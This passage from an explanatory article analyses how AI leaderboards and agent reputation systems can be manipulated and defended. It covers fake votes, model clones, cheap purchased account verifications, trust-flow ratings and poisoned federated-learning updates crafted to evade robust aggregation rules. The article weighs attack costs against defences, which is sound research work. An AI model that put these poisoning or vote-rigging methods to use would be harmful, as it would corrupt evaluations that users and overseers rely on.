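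To simulate manipulation, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added copies of existing votes in that language. Adding Hungarian votes raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and adding Croatian votes raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Some models moved after only 500 added votes. A sudden increase in Croatian votes would be easy to notice, but grouping prompts by qualities such as creativity or mathematical content, and adding votes from those groups instead, worked nearly as well, with gains of up to 14 places.

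These gains are probably too high, because the simulation copies old votes, including results that were due to chance. The study included any language with at least 20 contests. A model with a 50% chance of winning each contest will win 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time. If an attacker could search 40 languages with 20 contests each, the chance of finding at least one such result would be about 90%. The simulation then repeats that result up to 500 times, whereas a real attacker would need new votes, and the advantage would often disappear as they came in. This objection applies less to the 14-place result, because the content categories are much broader.

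### Adding models to help another model

In the three-model example, suppose a fourth model, D, joins and plays 100 contests against each of the others. A beats D 70–30, and B beats D 60–40. A's average win rate rises from 55% to 60% and B's from 56% to 57.3%, so A takes the lead. Bradley-Terry gives each model a single strength, so it can't represent that A is particularly good at beating D.

Fleisig and colleagues tried this by adding ten copies of whichever model helped the target most. The target usually gained one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. Combining the copies with chosen prompts produced the 45-place jump on a 55-model leaderboard, but only nine models rose more than ten places. The copies reused the old results of the model they duplicated, so the objection about repeated luck applies here too.

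Better evidence shows that the choice of models affects rankings even when nobody is cheating. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi removed the single most influential model from a set of Chatbot Arena votes. This shifted 28 of the other 63 models by up to ten places and made five changes to the membership of the top ten. An operator who retires an old model can therefore change how the remaining models rank.

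### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They needed to remove only two votes, or about 0.003%. In those votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved that version from second place to first.

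The two votes, 0.003% of the total, only reversed the order of two models that were almost tied. They don't show that the same fraction could put any model on top, which would make it the breakdown point. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in an NBA dataset. The most robust AI ranking came from MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also had only six models, and a short list is likely to have wider gaps between models.

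An attacker can't delete other people's votes, so the number of votes they would have to add matters more. On the same Chatbot Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the leader by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. (Removing the two votes described above was enough, so three and nine may not be the minimums either.) Adding nine votes works if the attacker can choose which two models to compare. If the site instead picked at random from the 2,016 possible pairs of 64 models, it would take about 18,000 comparisons for a particular pair to appear nine times. Min and colleagues showed that votes on many other pairs also help a little, so a real attack would need somewhere between nine and 18,000 votes.

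Attackers therefore need the fewest false votes when two models are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong order harms users least. Someone who picks the second-best model because of nine false votes will hardly notice the difference. But first place may be worth far more than second to the deployer, and that outside incentive doesn't shrink with the gap in quality.

### Private variants and clones

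Deployers can gain an advantage without false votes by entering several variants of a model. The private testing documented in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is one way to do this. Arena has published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated. The advantage depends largely on what happens to the private votes. In the earlier example with 27 identical copies of A, the luckiest copy showed about 171 successes out of 200. If the operator discards those results and collects 200 new ones after release, the expected number of successes returns to 160. Hays and colleagues argue that private testing gives no advantage from luck as long as the operator collects fresh votes in this way. A deployer may still learn which variant voters prefer, but that preference reflects a real difference between the models.

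Collecting fresh votes doesn't remove the advantage of entering several copies of a model when the deployer releases them all publicly. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket. Each collects its own votes, so some rank higher by luck, and the deployer can advertise whichever ranks highest. If ten deployers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

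Evidence from the live site suggests that luck alone can give identical models different ranks. According to Hays and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which identical copies of a model were submitted to Arena and one placed several ranks above another. Arena's published margins of error for the two overlapped, so their scores were consistent by Arena's own standard.

Hays and colleagues simulated new votes to see how much clones could gain, using Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places with one clone. The gains were largest on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, where luck matters most. Real voters may be less consistent than the simulated ones, who followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

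Hays and colleagues' remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each deployer to rank its own models in advance. The system then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its deployer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1,390 and 1,412 by luck. If the deployer ranked the first copy on top, the second drops to 1,390, but if it ranked the second on top, that copy keeps its 1,412. Either way, the deployer's best score is that of the copy it ranked on top, just as if it had entered only that copy. The remedy doesn't require identifying clones, and they prove that any remaining gain from cloning shrinks toward zero as votes accumulate.

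The system can discourage even honest deployers from ranking their own models accurately. A firm with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one may not want to rank the closed model first, because an unlucky score for the closed model would pull down the open model in the ranking of open models. Hays and colleagues suggest making the correction separately for each leaderboard, or ignoring the deployer's order once the votes clearly separate two models. A more serious weakness for preventing manipulation is that the system must know who owns each model. A deployer can regain its extra chance at a lucky score by entering its second copy through another company.

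### What the defences can do

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, several of whom are among the paper's authors, on making false votes more expensive. They divide the attack cost into three parts:

attack cost = accounts × price per account + comparisons × price per comparison + cost of learning to recognize the target

They estimate that the last part would cost $440, which is nearly the total cost if one account can make unlimited free comparisons. When the paper came out, Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. If each account could make only 100 comparisons, moving the second-ranked model to first would take 450 accounts, and the cost would depend mainly on the price of an account.

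If the leaderboard refused repeated prompts, this attack would be even more expensive, because the attacker has to prepare for each prompt separately. At the estimated $2.20 per prompt, the 45,000 comparisons would cost $99,000. But Min and colleagues could identify models nearly as well on prompts they hadn't prepared for, so a better-equipped attacker may avoid most of this cost. Even the full $99,000 would not deter a large AI company that expected first place to bring in millions.

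Arena can also look for unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's votes with those of typical users. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those cases. Publishing a slightly wrong ranking would expose the second group, since their votes would reproduce its errors. Larger errors would make these attackers easier to detect, but would also make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

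Min and colleagues tested similar checks against their own attacks. Suspending users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain for an attacker who skipped every pair without the target, but attackers who varied their votes evaded this check. A check for unusual preferences caught one version of the attack on all pairs. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

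Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting, which would hinder an attacker waiting for one model to appear. But ordinary users skip votes too, so a strict rule could drive away many honest people. Arena reports over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every nine conversations, although some of those conversations may not have been comparisons.

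Another option is to filter individual votes instead of voters. Min and colleagues discarded any vote for a model that the existing scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning. Their two attacks on all pairs still gained six and seven places, down from about ten. The filter also distorts honest results, which this test didn't measure. If A should beat B 71% of the time, the filter discards every honest win for B, and A's record against B becomes perfect. The filter would probably also discard upsets like the two that decided first place in the Huang and Shen study, changing the leader even without an attacker.

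To limit the gains from adding models, Fleisig and colleagues tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, following a variant of the Borda count used in Nauru. The largest gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

One proposed defense against manipulation through chosen prompts is to sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight. The proposal includes no measurements of how well this works, and it could easily backfire. If 40 languages count equally, a language with 20 votes out of 100,000 determines 2.5% of the score instead of 0.02%. An attacker could then take over a small language with very few votes. Robust averages, which limit the influence of extreme inputs, are also less effective when each false vote looks ordinary on its own.

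Arena could also rank models as tied when the votes don't clearly separate them. As of March 2026 it didn't allow ties, according to Hays and colleagues. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving one model past another took about 13 times as many changes on average when the lead had to exceed the margins of error. Allowing ties would therefore make sole first place much harder to gain by manipulation. A shared first place would still be easy to gain, since a model just outside the tied group needs only a small improvement in its score to join it.

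## Limiting the influence of fake identities

A limit on votes per user only works if attackers can't open more accounts. People who run a ranking can try to prevent extra accounts, or they can limit how much influence those accounts have. Prevention is hard to enforce because verified accounts sell for a few cents. There are proofs that limiting influence can work, but each method has to start from something the attacker doesn't control, such as a user's own past purchases.

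### Why counting accounts fails

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers are different parties. It sees only their identities, such as the keys they sign messages with, and one party can make any number of keys. If no authority vouches for the strangers, the only direct evidence that they are different is that together they can do something one party couldn't do alone. For example, the operator of a ranking could send every account a hard computational puzzle and accept only the accounts that solve it within a minute.

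Douceur's proofs imply that a party with 67 times the computing power of the weakest participant the system must admit can solve 67 puzzles in the time allowed and open 67 accounts. A puzzle easy enough for an ordinary phone is therefore little obstacle to an AI company. The system also has to test all accounts at the same moment. Otherwise a single machine can solve their puzzles one after another and build up any number of accounts.

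Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent fake identities. If each newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten colluding parties can vouch for an unlimited number of fake accounts. Even one party with no special resources can get several identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, it could present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities.

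Douceur concluded that a large system needs some authority to establish identities, because nobody can test all participants at once or count on them having similar resources. This authority may be easy to overlook, as when a site that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers a person can get.

### What a verified account costs

Phone numbers for confirming new accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to receive a site's confirmation text. The sellers run banks of thousands of SIM cards and offer this service for more than 500 sites. The table applies the average prices for the year to July 2025 to the running example, in which A's deployer needs either 67 invented successes or 13 invented failures to overtake B.

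| Country of the phone number | Average price | 67 accounts | 13 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $5.36 | $1.04 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $6.70 | $1.30 |
| United States | $0.26 | $17.42 | $3.38 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $217.08 | $42.12 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $330.31 | $64.09 |

Some purchased verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. A buyer who had to pay for every failure at the worse provider would still spend only about $83 on 67 US accounts, less than 1% of a $10,000 gain.

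Fake accounts with Japanese or Australian phone numbers cost more because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers must show photo ID. But this only protects a ranking that is limited to phone numbers from those countries. Even then, if 13 invented failures could earn someone $10,000, each account would have to cost more than $769, about 156 times the Japanese price, to make the lie unprofitable. Honest users have to pass the same check without the prospect of that gain, so a check anywhere near that expensive would drive them away first.

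### Proof of personhood

A stricter check, called proof of personhood, gives each living person at most one credential, for example after scanning their iris or verifying a government document. This would stop A's deployer from opening 67 accounts alone, however much computing power it had. The check depends on whoever issues the credentials, as Douceur's argument would predict.

It doesn't stop the deployer from paying 67 people. Some Amazon sellers paid reviewers an average commission of $6.24 on top of a refund. At that rate, 67 people would cost $418 and 13 would cost $81. People might want more for a false report on an AI system, since the Amazon reviewers also got a free product. Recruiting people is also riskier than buying phone numbers, because any of them could reveal the scheme. But the price per person would have to rise more than a hundredfold to make the 13-person attack unprofitable.

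People can also sell or rent their credentials. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises automatic delivery and says some accounts are already "identity-verified". The advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work, but it suggests there is demand for them.

Proof of personhood also suits AI agents that file reports poorly. One person may legitimately run thousands of agents, so the ranking would have to count reports by owner. A company whose agents had completed 10,000 tasks would then have the same influence as a hobbyist who had completed one. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a credential certifies who somebody is, which is no evidence of how good their service is.

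### Why equal treatment fails

If fake accounts get in, the ranking needs a formula that gives them little influence. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric formula can do this. They represent a reputation system as a network in which each link records how much one participant trusts another or has received from them. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so swapping participants' names wouldn't change anyone's score.

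*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) restates Cheng and Friedman's two standards for resistance to fake identities. Under value Sybil-proofness, no fake identity can get a higher score than the attacker would have had without it. Under rank Sybil-proofness, attackers can't use fake identities to catch up with anyone who previously ranked above them.

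The proof that symmetric formulas fail the rank standard relies on copying the whole network. Suppose an attacker ranks below an honest participant named Hana. The attacker creates a fake counterpart for every participant, including Hana, and a fake link for every real link. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so a symmetric formula must give the fake Hana the same score as the real one. The attacker now controls an identity that ranks equal to her. The only symmetric formula that avoids this gives everybody the same score, so it can't rank anyone.

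Copying a network of 1,000 participants would take 1,000 fake accounts, which would cost $260 at the US price if the links were free. Real attacks can be much smaller. But the proof also suggests a defense. Hana's friends know which of the two networks they belong to, so a formula that starts from one of them can distinguish the original from the copy, though it will give different users different rankings.

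### Trust as a flow

Maximum flow is one such formula. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one participant places in another. A participant's score is the most trust that could flow through all the pipes at once from the user requesting the score to that participant.

Suppose a user trusts her colleague for 10 units and a deployer for 2, and the colleague trusts the deployer for 3. The deployer then opens a fake account and gives it 1,000 units of trust. The deployer's score is 5, with 2 units coming directly from the user and 3 through the colleague. The fake account's score is also 5, because any trust that reaches it from the user has to pass through the deployer.

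The maximum flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity of links whose removal separates them. Here, the smallest cut consists of the two links into the deployer, which have a combined capacity of 5. Maximum flow meets the value standard because the deployer can add accounts and links beyond that cut without increasing the flow across it.

A fake account can't score more than 5, but a hundred of them can each score 5, so a ranking that weighted each report by its author's score would give them a combined weight of 500. Stannat and colleagues consider the two standards too weak because an attacker may benefit from the total. To prevent this, the ranking has to calculate the flow to all the reporters together, so that the fake accounts share the same 5 units.

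Stannat and colleagues also describe maximum flow as meeting the rank standard. This holds if an attacker can only add accounts and links, but an attacker who withdraws trust can change the order. Suppose the user trusts the deployer for 5 units and a rival for 4, and the deployer trusts the rival for 2. Maximum flow gives the rival 6 and the deployer 5. If the deployer withdraws its trust in the rival, the rival falls to 4 and the deployer takes the lead without opening any accounts.

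### Anduin: ratings from payments

Few users have declared how much they trust each other, so Ramji and colleagues, at the payments company Circle, built a flow network from purchases. Their system, Anduin, uses 66 million payments that software agents made through x402, a protocol for buying online services automatically. The payments came from about 163,000 buyers between March and August 2026 and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

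Anduin starts with the providers that a buyer has already paid. It finds co-users, who are other buyers who paid the same providers, and then finds the other providers those co-users paid. It rates each of these other providers based on the payments that connect it to the original buyer.

The researchers compare three versions of the rating using an example in which a buyer has paid a familiar provider $4. Another customer of that provider has paid it $8 and a new provider $8, and a third customer has paid each of them $1.

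- The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. The buyer's own $4 payment limits it to 4.
- The sum rating lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately. The first co-user contributes 4 and the second 1, for a total of 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who paid both providers, and lets them share the result. With two co-users, the limit is 8, and so is the rating.

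Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars with a buyer's familiar providers can't give its own new provider a rating above *m*, however many accounts it opens. Payments between the attacker's own accounts cost only transaction fees, but each route to the buyer must also include a payment to a familiar provider. Those payments form a cut with a total capacity of *m*.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days. They could test only 813 of about 137,000 buyers, because most never came back. Those tested had an average of 381 providers to choose from. The table compares Anduin's ratings with three simpler rules, using the same payment weights the researchers used to calculate attack costs.

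| Rating rule | Actual choice ranked first | Cost to rank first for all 813 buyers | Cost to reach the top 25 for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

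Anduin's amplified rating is about as accurate as counting co-users and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The attack costs 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. Someone with $10,000 to gain would still find it worthwhile, although that is about a quarter of these buyers' total spending. A different weighting raises the amplified rating's accuracy to 23.6%, but the researchers didn't price an attack on that version. The flow rating does badly because many providers reach the same limit and tie.

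An attacker can also target a single buyer. Ranking first for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, cost $291, or 2.3% of that spending. These costs count every payment to a familiar provider as a loss, so the real cost is lower if the attacker has any use for the service it receives.

The proof also assumes that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's provider, which wouldn't be true of an established deployer like A's. In the example with two co-users, suppose the new provider secretly controls the second co-user's account. Without that account, all three ratings would be 4. Its $1 payment to the familiar provider leaves the flow rating unchanged and raises the sum rating to 5, but it doubles the amplified rating to 8. A one-cent payment would also double the amplified rating, because the extra account lets the honest co-user's $8 count in full. The most accurate version of Anduin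 is therefore easier to manipulate for a deployer that already has real customers. The measured attack costs don't reflect this because they are for a newly added provider.

The attacker also must not control any of the buyer's familiar providers. If the buyer once spent $4 on another of the attacker's services, the attacker can use each fake account to add as much as $4 to the sum rating and pay only two transaction fees, or about 3.4 cents.

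Even without an attack, Anduin predicts what buyers will choose next, which may differ from what works best. A payment shows that somebody bought a service, but not that the task succeeded. Anduin also can't rate anything for a buyer with no purchase history, or rate a provider that no co-user has tried.

### AgentValve: limiting losses

*AgentValve* also uses flow, but to limit how much honest agents can lose to dishonest providers. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if the routes from buyer to provider have enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

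Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a dishonest provider, and no other honest agent trusts it or its fake accounts. Honest buyers can then have at most $20 at risk. After four $5 payments, the system blocks a fifth until one of the four is resolved. If all four buyers report that the provider cheated them, the $20 of capacity is used up and the provider can't take any more from honest buyers.

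Dishonest buyers could use the same rule to sabotage honest providers with false complaints, as A's deployer might do to B. *AgentValve* limits this by requiring an attacker to pay an honest agent and give it good feedback before routing payments through the honest part of the network. The attacker's false complaints also use up this access. If routes can have at most four links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most $3 of trust between them. A rival could still find this worthwhile, especially if it can use what it buys.

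In tests based on Ethereum transactions from January to August 2026, honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. That may be reasonable for a $20 task, but it is 4 to 21 times the median payment in the Anduin data.

To supply the network's first trust, *AgentValve* assumes a set of honest participants called TrustRoots, gives them some trust to extend, and has new providers pay one of them for an initial link. Somebody must therefore choose the TrustRoots, which brings back a form of central authority. If a TrustRoot is corrupt, the trust that others extend to it adds to what they can lose.

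### Making reporters earn influence

Resnick and Sami limit the influence of fake accounts by basing each reporter's influence on past accuracy, without a network of trust. In their influence limiter, each report changes a prediction of how much a particular user will like something. When the user later tries and rates it, the system checks whether the report brought the prediction closer to that rating. Helpful reports increase the reporter's future influence and misleading ones reduce it.

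The limiter caps the damage a reporter can do at the amount of good its past reports have done, plus a small starting allowance. If the designer wants to limit total damage to *c* and expects at most *n* fake accounts, each account's allowance is *c*/*n*. With a damage limit of 1 and up to 1,000 fake accounts, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001, so thirteen new accounts reporting failures against B would barely change its score.

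Honest newcomers also start with one thousandth of full influence, so the limiter discards most of what their first reports could contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest reporter grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*/*c*. Roughly speaking, if a reporter's influence could double with each accurate report, it would take ten reports to grow from a thousandth to full influence, and 20 from a millionth. Protecting against a thousand times as many fake accounts would therefore delay each honest reporter's full influence by only about ten reports.

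They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. A well-informed reporter and one who guesses at random look much the same until they have filed many reports, so any limit on the guesser's influence also limits the expert's. A system that can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts therefore has to ignore everyone. In an AI ranking, occasional users may never file the 10 or 20 reports needed to gain much influence.

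The guarantee covers only the total error in the predictions. A's deployer could build up influence with accurate reports about systems it doesn't compete with, then use all of it on false reports about B. Apart from their small allowances, its accounts would have improved the predictions overall at least as much as they worsened them, but the deployer would still collect the $10,000. The limiter also depends on users continuing to try systems and rate them honestly, because their ratings are its only test of whether earlier reports were accurate.

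### Abandoning a bad name

A deployer can also use new identities one after another, registering A under a new name if its record is poor. With a true success rate of 80%, A has about a one in three chance of succeeding on all of its first five tasks, which would give it a 100% record and put it ahead of B. If the deployer registers three new names, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will succeed on all of its first five tasks.

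Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that when people can change names freely, newcomers have to be treated with suspicion, since otherwise cheats could always come back as newcomers. Honest newcomers therefore have to earn trust even though they have done nothing wrong. *Internet 3.0*, a proposed ranking system for AI agents by Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), takes the same approach. Unless its owner puts down a deposit or provides stronger verification, a new identity starts with limited influence, which grows over several reporting periods.

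Suppose the ranking adds ten imaginary failures to every system's record. If A takes a new name and reports five successes, it scores 33%, compared with 76% under its old name and 81% for B, so starting again no longer helps A. But an honest newcomer with a 95% success rate would need about 58 tasks to overtake B, even though it should have ranked above B from the start. If users avoid low-ranked systems, it may never get those tasks.

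*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when a deployer would rather cheat and change its name than keep its reputation. If an established name earns $100 more a month than a new one, and a new name takes three months to catch up, cheating costs the deployer $300 in lost profit, plus whatever it pays to register again. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile on a job that offers a $1,000 gain but not on one that offers $200.

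A better reputation also attracts larger jobs, so the deployer has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Whether it becomes more honest depends on which grows faster. In the example, a deposit of $800, forfeited for cheating, would raise the deployer's total loss to $1,100, enough to protect the $1,000 job. However, honest deployers have to lock up the same $800, and Gatta and colleagues note that this can affect how much effort they put into their work. Someone also has to establish that the deployer cheated before taking its deposit.

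### Separate reporters with the same evidence

Counting reports could be misleading even if every account belonged to a different honest person. Three clients might each test an AI system, or they might all repeat what they read in the same review. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls a report an epistemic Sybil when it adds no information to the reports already collected, even if a real, sincere person wrote every word of it.

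Suppose a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and two reporters who are each right 70% of the time both call it good. The probability that it is good is 84.5% if they judged independently, but only 70% if one copied the other. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports and the reporters' usual accuracy can give the right answer both times. Bara proves that any such formula is wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases.

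Comparing the wording of reports may help identify copies, but it isn't reliable. In one of Bara's experiments, a small language model wrote reports on fictional companies' revenue, and a program grouped similar reports to estimate how many separate sources they had. Changing how the reports were presented moved the estimate by 1.4 groups on average, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources had almost no effect.

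Bara also tested a formula that treats every report as independent. With one report per company, the formula's 95% confidence ranges contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports based on the same document, they contained it only 26% of the time, because the extra reports made the ranges much narrower without making the estimates much more accurate. With 16 reports from 16 different documents, they contained it 93% of the time.

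The 32 reports also shared errors because the same model had written them. By Bara's formulas and measurements, they contained about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. An AI ranking could have the same problem if thousands of honest clients used one popular model to judge whether their tasks had succeeded. Each client would have a separate account, a real purchase and a different task, but their reports would share that model's mistakes.

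A ranking would need records of where each report came from, including the documents and models behind it, to correctly discount reports that share a source. Bara warns that these records can't rule out an unrecorded shared source, and that people who want to appear independent have a reason to falsify them.

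## Data poisoning in federated learning and robust averaging

Even a strict limit on identities will let in some dishonest reporters, so the aggregation rule has to work despite false reports that nobody can recognize. Much of the research on this problem comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one AI model without sharing their data. Since 2017, researchers have designed averages that a dishonest minority can't fully control, and other researchers have found ways around them. Rankings can use only some of these results, mainly because a report of success or failure contains little information.

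### How federated learning works

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes federated learning as three steps that a central server and a set of devices repeat. First, the server sends every device the current model. Each device then adjusts the model to fit its own data, such as what its owner has typed, and sends back the result, called an update. Finally, the server combines the updates into a new model, usually by averaging them.

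In federated learning, the server never receives the participants' data, so it can't check whether an update is honest. The operator of a ranking has the same problem when a client reports on a task that nobody else observed. In both cases, honest participants may also disagree because their data or tasks differ.

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the data on a device, for example by labeling pictures of a 1 as a 7, and the device computes its update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the device's software and sends any update they like. Data poisoning is weaker because some updates can't result from any data, however false. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope is always 0 or 1, so only an attacker who writes the update directly can fake a slope of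 50.

In a ranking, source manipulation resembles data poisoning, because honest clients accurately report what the deployer arranged for them to see. Inventing a report is closer to model poisoning.

### Four ways to combine seven updates

Suppose seven devices each send a value for one parameter. Six are honest and send 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, which average 4.5. The seventh sends 100.

The **mean** of all seven is 18.1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one dishonest participant can move any weighted average to any value. The ERC-8004 registry's average has the same weakness.

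The **median** is the middle value, 5. The **trimmed mean** drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, which average 5.2. Real models have many parameters, so the server calculates a separate median or trimmed mean for each parameter. This "coordinate-wise" method can produce a model that no device sent. If three devices send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0).

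Blanchard and colleagues introduced **Krum**, which selects one device's whole update. If there are *n* updates and at most *f* are dishonest, Krum scores each update by adding its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates, then selects the one with the lowest score. With seven updates and one dishonest device, each score uses the four nearest neighbors. For the value 4, these are 5, 2, 6 and 1, with squared distances of 1, 4, 4 and 9, so its score is 18.

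| Update | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum score | 51 | 30 | 18 | 27 | 30 | 99 | 35,358 |

Krum therefore chooses 4. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Averaging the six with the lowest scores gives 4.5, the same as the mean of the honest updates.

When Krum scores an update, it ignores the updates farthest from it, because two colluders could otherwise use distant values to get one of their own updates chosen. Suppose five honest devices send 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and two dishonest ones send 100 and 582. The mean of all seven is 100, so 100 has the smallest total squared distance to the others, and a rule that counted every distance would choose it. Krum, set to expect two dishonest devices, counts only the distances to each value's three nearest neighbors and chooses 4.

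### How many false updates each rule can withstand

The mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, but the other rules withstand more false inputs before an attacker controls the result. The table shows how many dishonest participants out of 100 each rule is designed to tolerate at most. Bulyan is a later rule that uses Krum to select a set of updates and then takes a kind of trimmed mean.

| Rule | Condition on the number of dishonest participants, *f* | Most allowed out of 100 |
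|---|---|---|
| Mean | *f* = 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 at each end | *f* no more than the number dropped at each end | 20 |
| Bulyan | *f* ≤ (*n* − 3)/4 | 24 |
| Krum | 2*f* + 2 < *n* | 48 |
| Median | *f* < *n*/2 | 49 |

All of these rules except the mean and median require somebody to guess *f* in advance, and the operator of an open ranking has little basis for this guess. Guessing too low can distort the result. If a second device in the first example sends 100 instead of 9, the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end rises from 5.2 to 23.4.

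Keeping the share of false reports below the breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two false ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. The error is small and the median is within the honest range, but it has the wrong sign. If these numbers were estimates of B's lead over A, the median would put A first even though most reporters were honest.

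### Lies within the honest range

Early defenses relied on harmful updates being far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that many updates, each falsified only slightly and in the same direction, can also damage the model.

In the paper's worked example, an attacker controls 24 of 50 devices, two short of a majority. The honest values follow a bell curve, so a few will be unusually high by chance. The attacker estimates the curve from its own devices' data and has all 24 report the same value, 1.75 standard deviations above the average. If at least two honest devices report higher values, a majority of the values are at or above the attacker's, and the attacker's value becomes the median.

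This calculation is slightly optimistic, because two or more of the 26 honest devices would be that high only about 28% of the time. The rest of the time, the median still falls among or next to the highest honest values, usually more than one standard deviation too high.

The same false updates also got past Krum and Bulyan. An update that is slightly wrong in every parameter can be closer to the others than an honest one, since an honest update nearly always has a few parameters far from the average. In experiments on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, corrupting 20% of the devices reduced the model's accuracy by 50%.

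Fang and colleagues designed attacks for particular rules. In each round, their attacker works out which way the model would move without an attack, then finds the false updates that the rule will still accept and that push the model furthest the other way. In handwritten digit recognition, the attack raised the error rate under Krum from 11% to 75%. The rules' mathematical guarantees still held, because they describe how quickly errors shrink as data accumulates and leave out constant factors, which can be large.

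An attacker doesn't always need many devices. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports that in a test with ten participants, Krum chose the one malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

Fang and colleagues also tested a defense that discards updates that make the model worse on a trusted set of examples. It worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but often failed against their attack on Krum. A ranking system could similarly check reporters against tasks with known ground truth, but someone would have to establish that ground truth. More recently, *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules that doesn't require the attackers to collude, and *EnCAgg* (2026) proposes a defense based on clustering updates.

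### Looking for updates that are too similar

Sybil identities make poisoning much easier. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh trained a digit-reading model with ten honest participants, each holding all the examples of a different digit. One fake participant with 1s labeled as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. A second fake participant raised this to 96.2%, because the two outnumbered the only honest participant with pictures of 1s.

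Their defense, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are unusually similar. It adds up each participant's past updates and measures the angle between every pair of totals. It doesn't require the number of attackers as an input. FoolsGold largely prevented the attack even when 990 Sybils faced ten honest participants. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other participant was submitting similar updates. Sybils can also try to look different by working in pairs, with one adding random noise to its update and the other subtracting the same noise, so that the noise cancels out when the server combines the updates.

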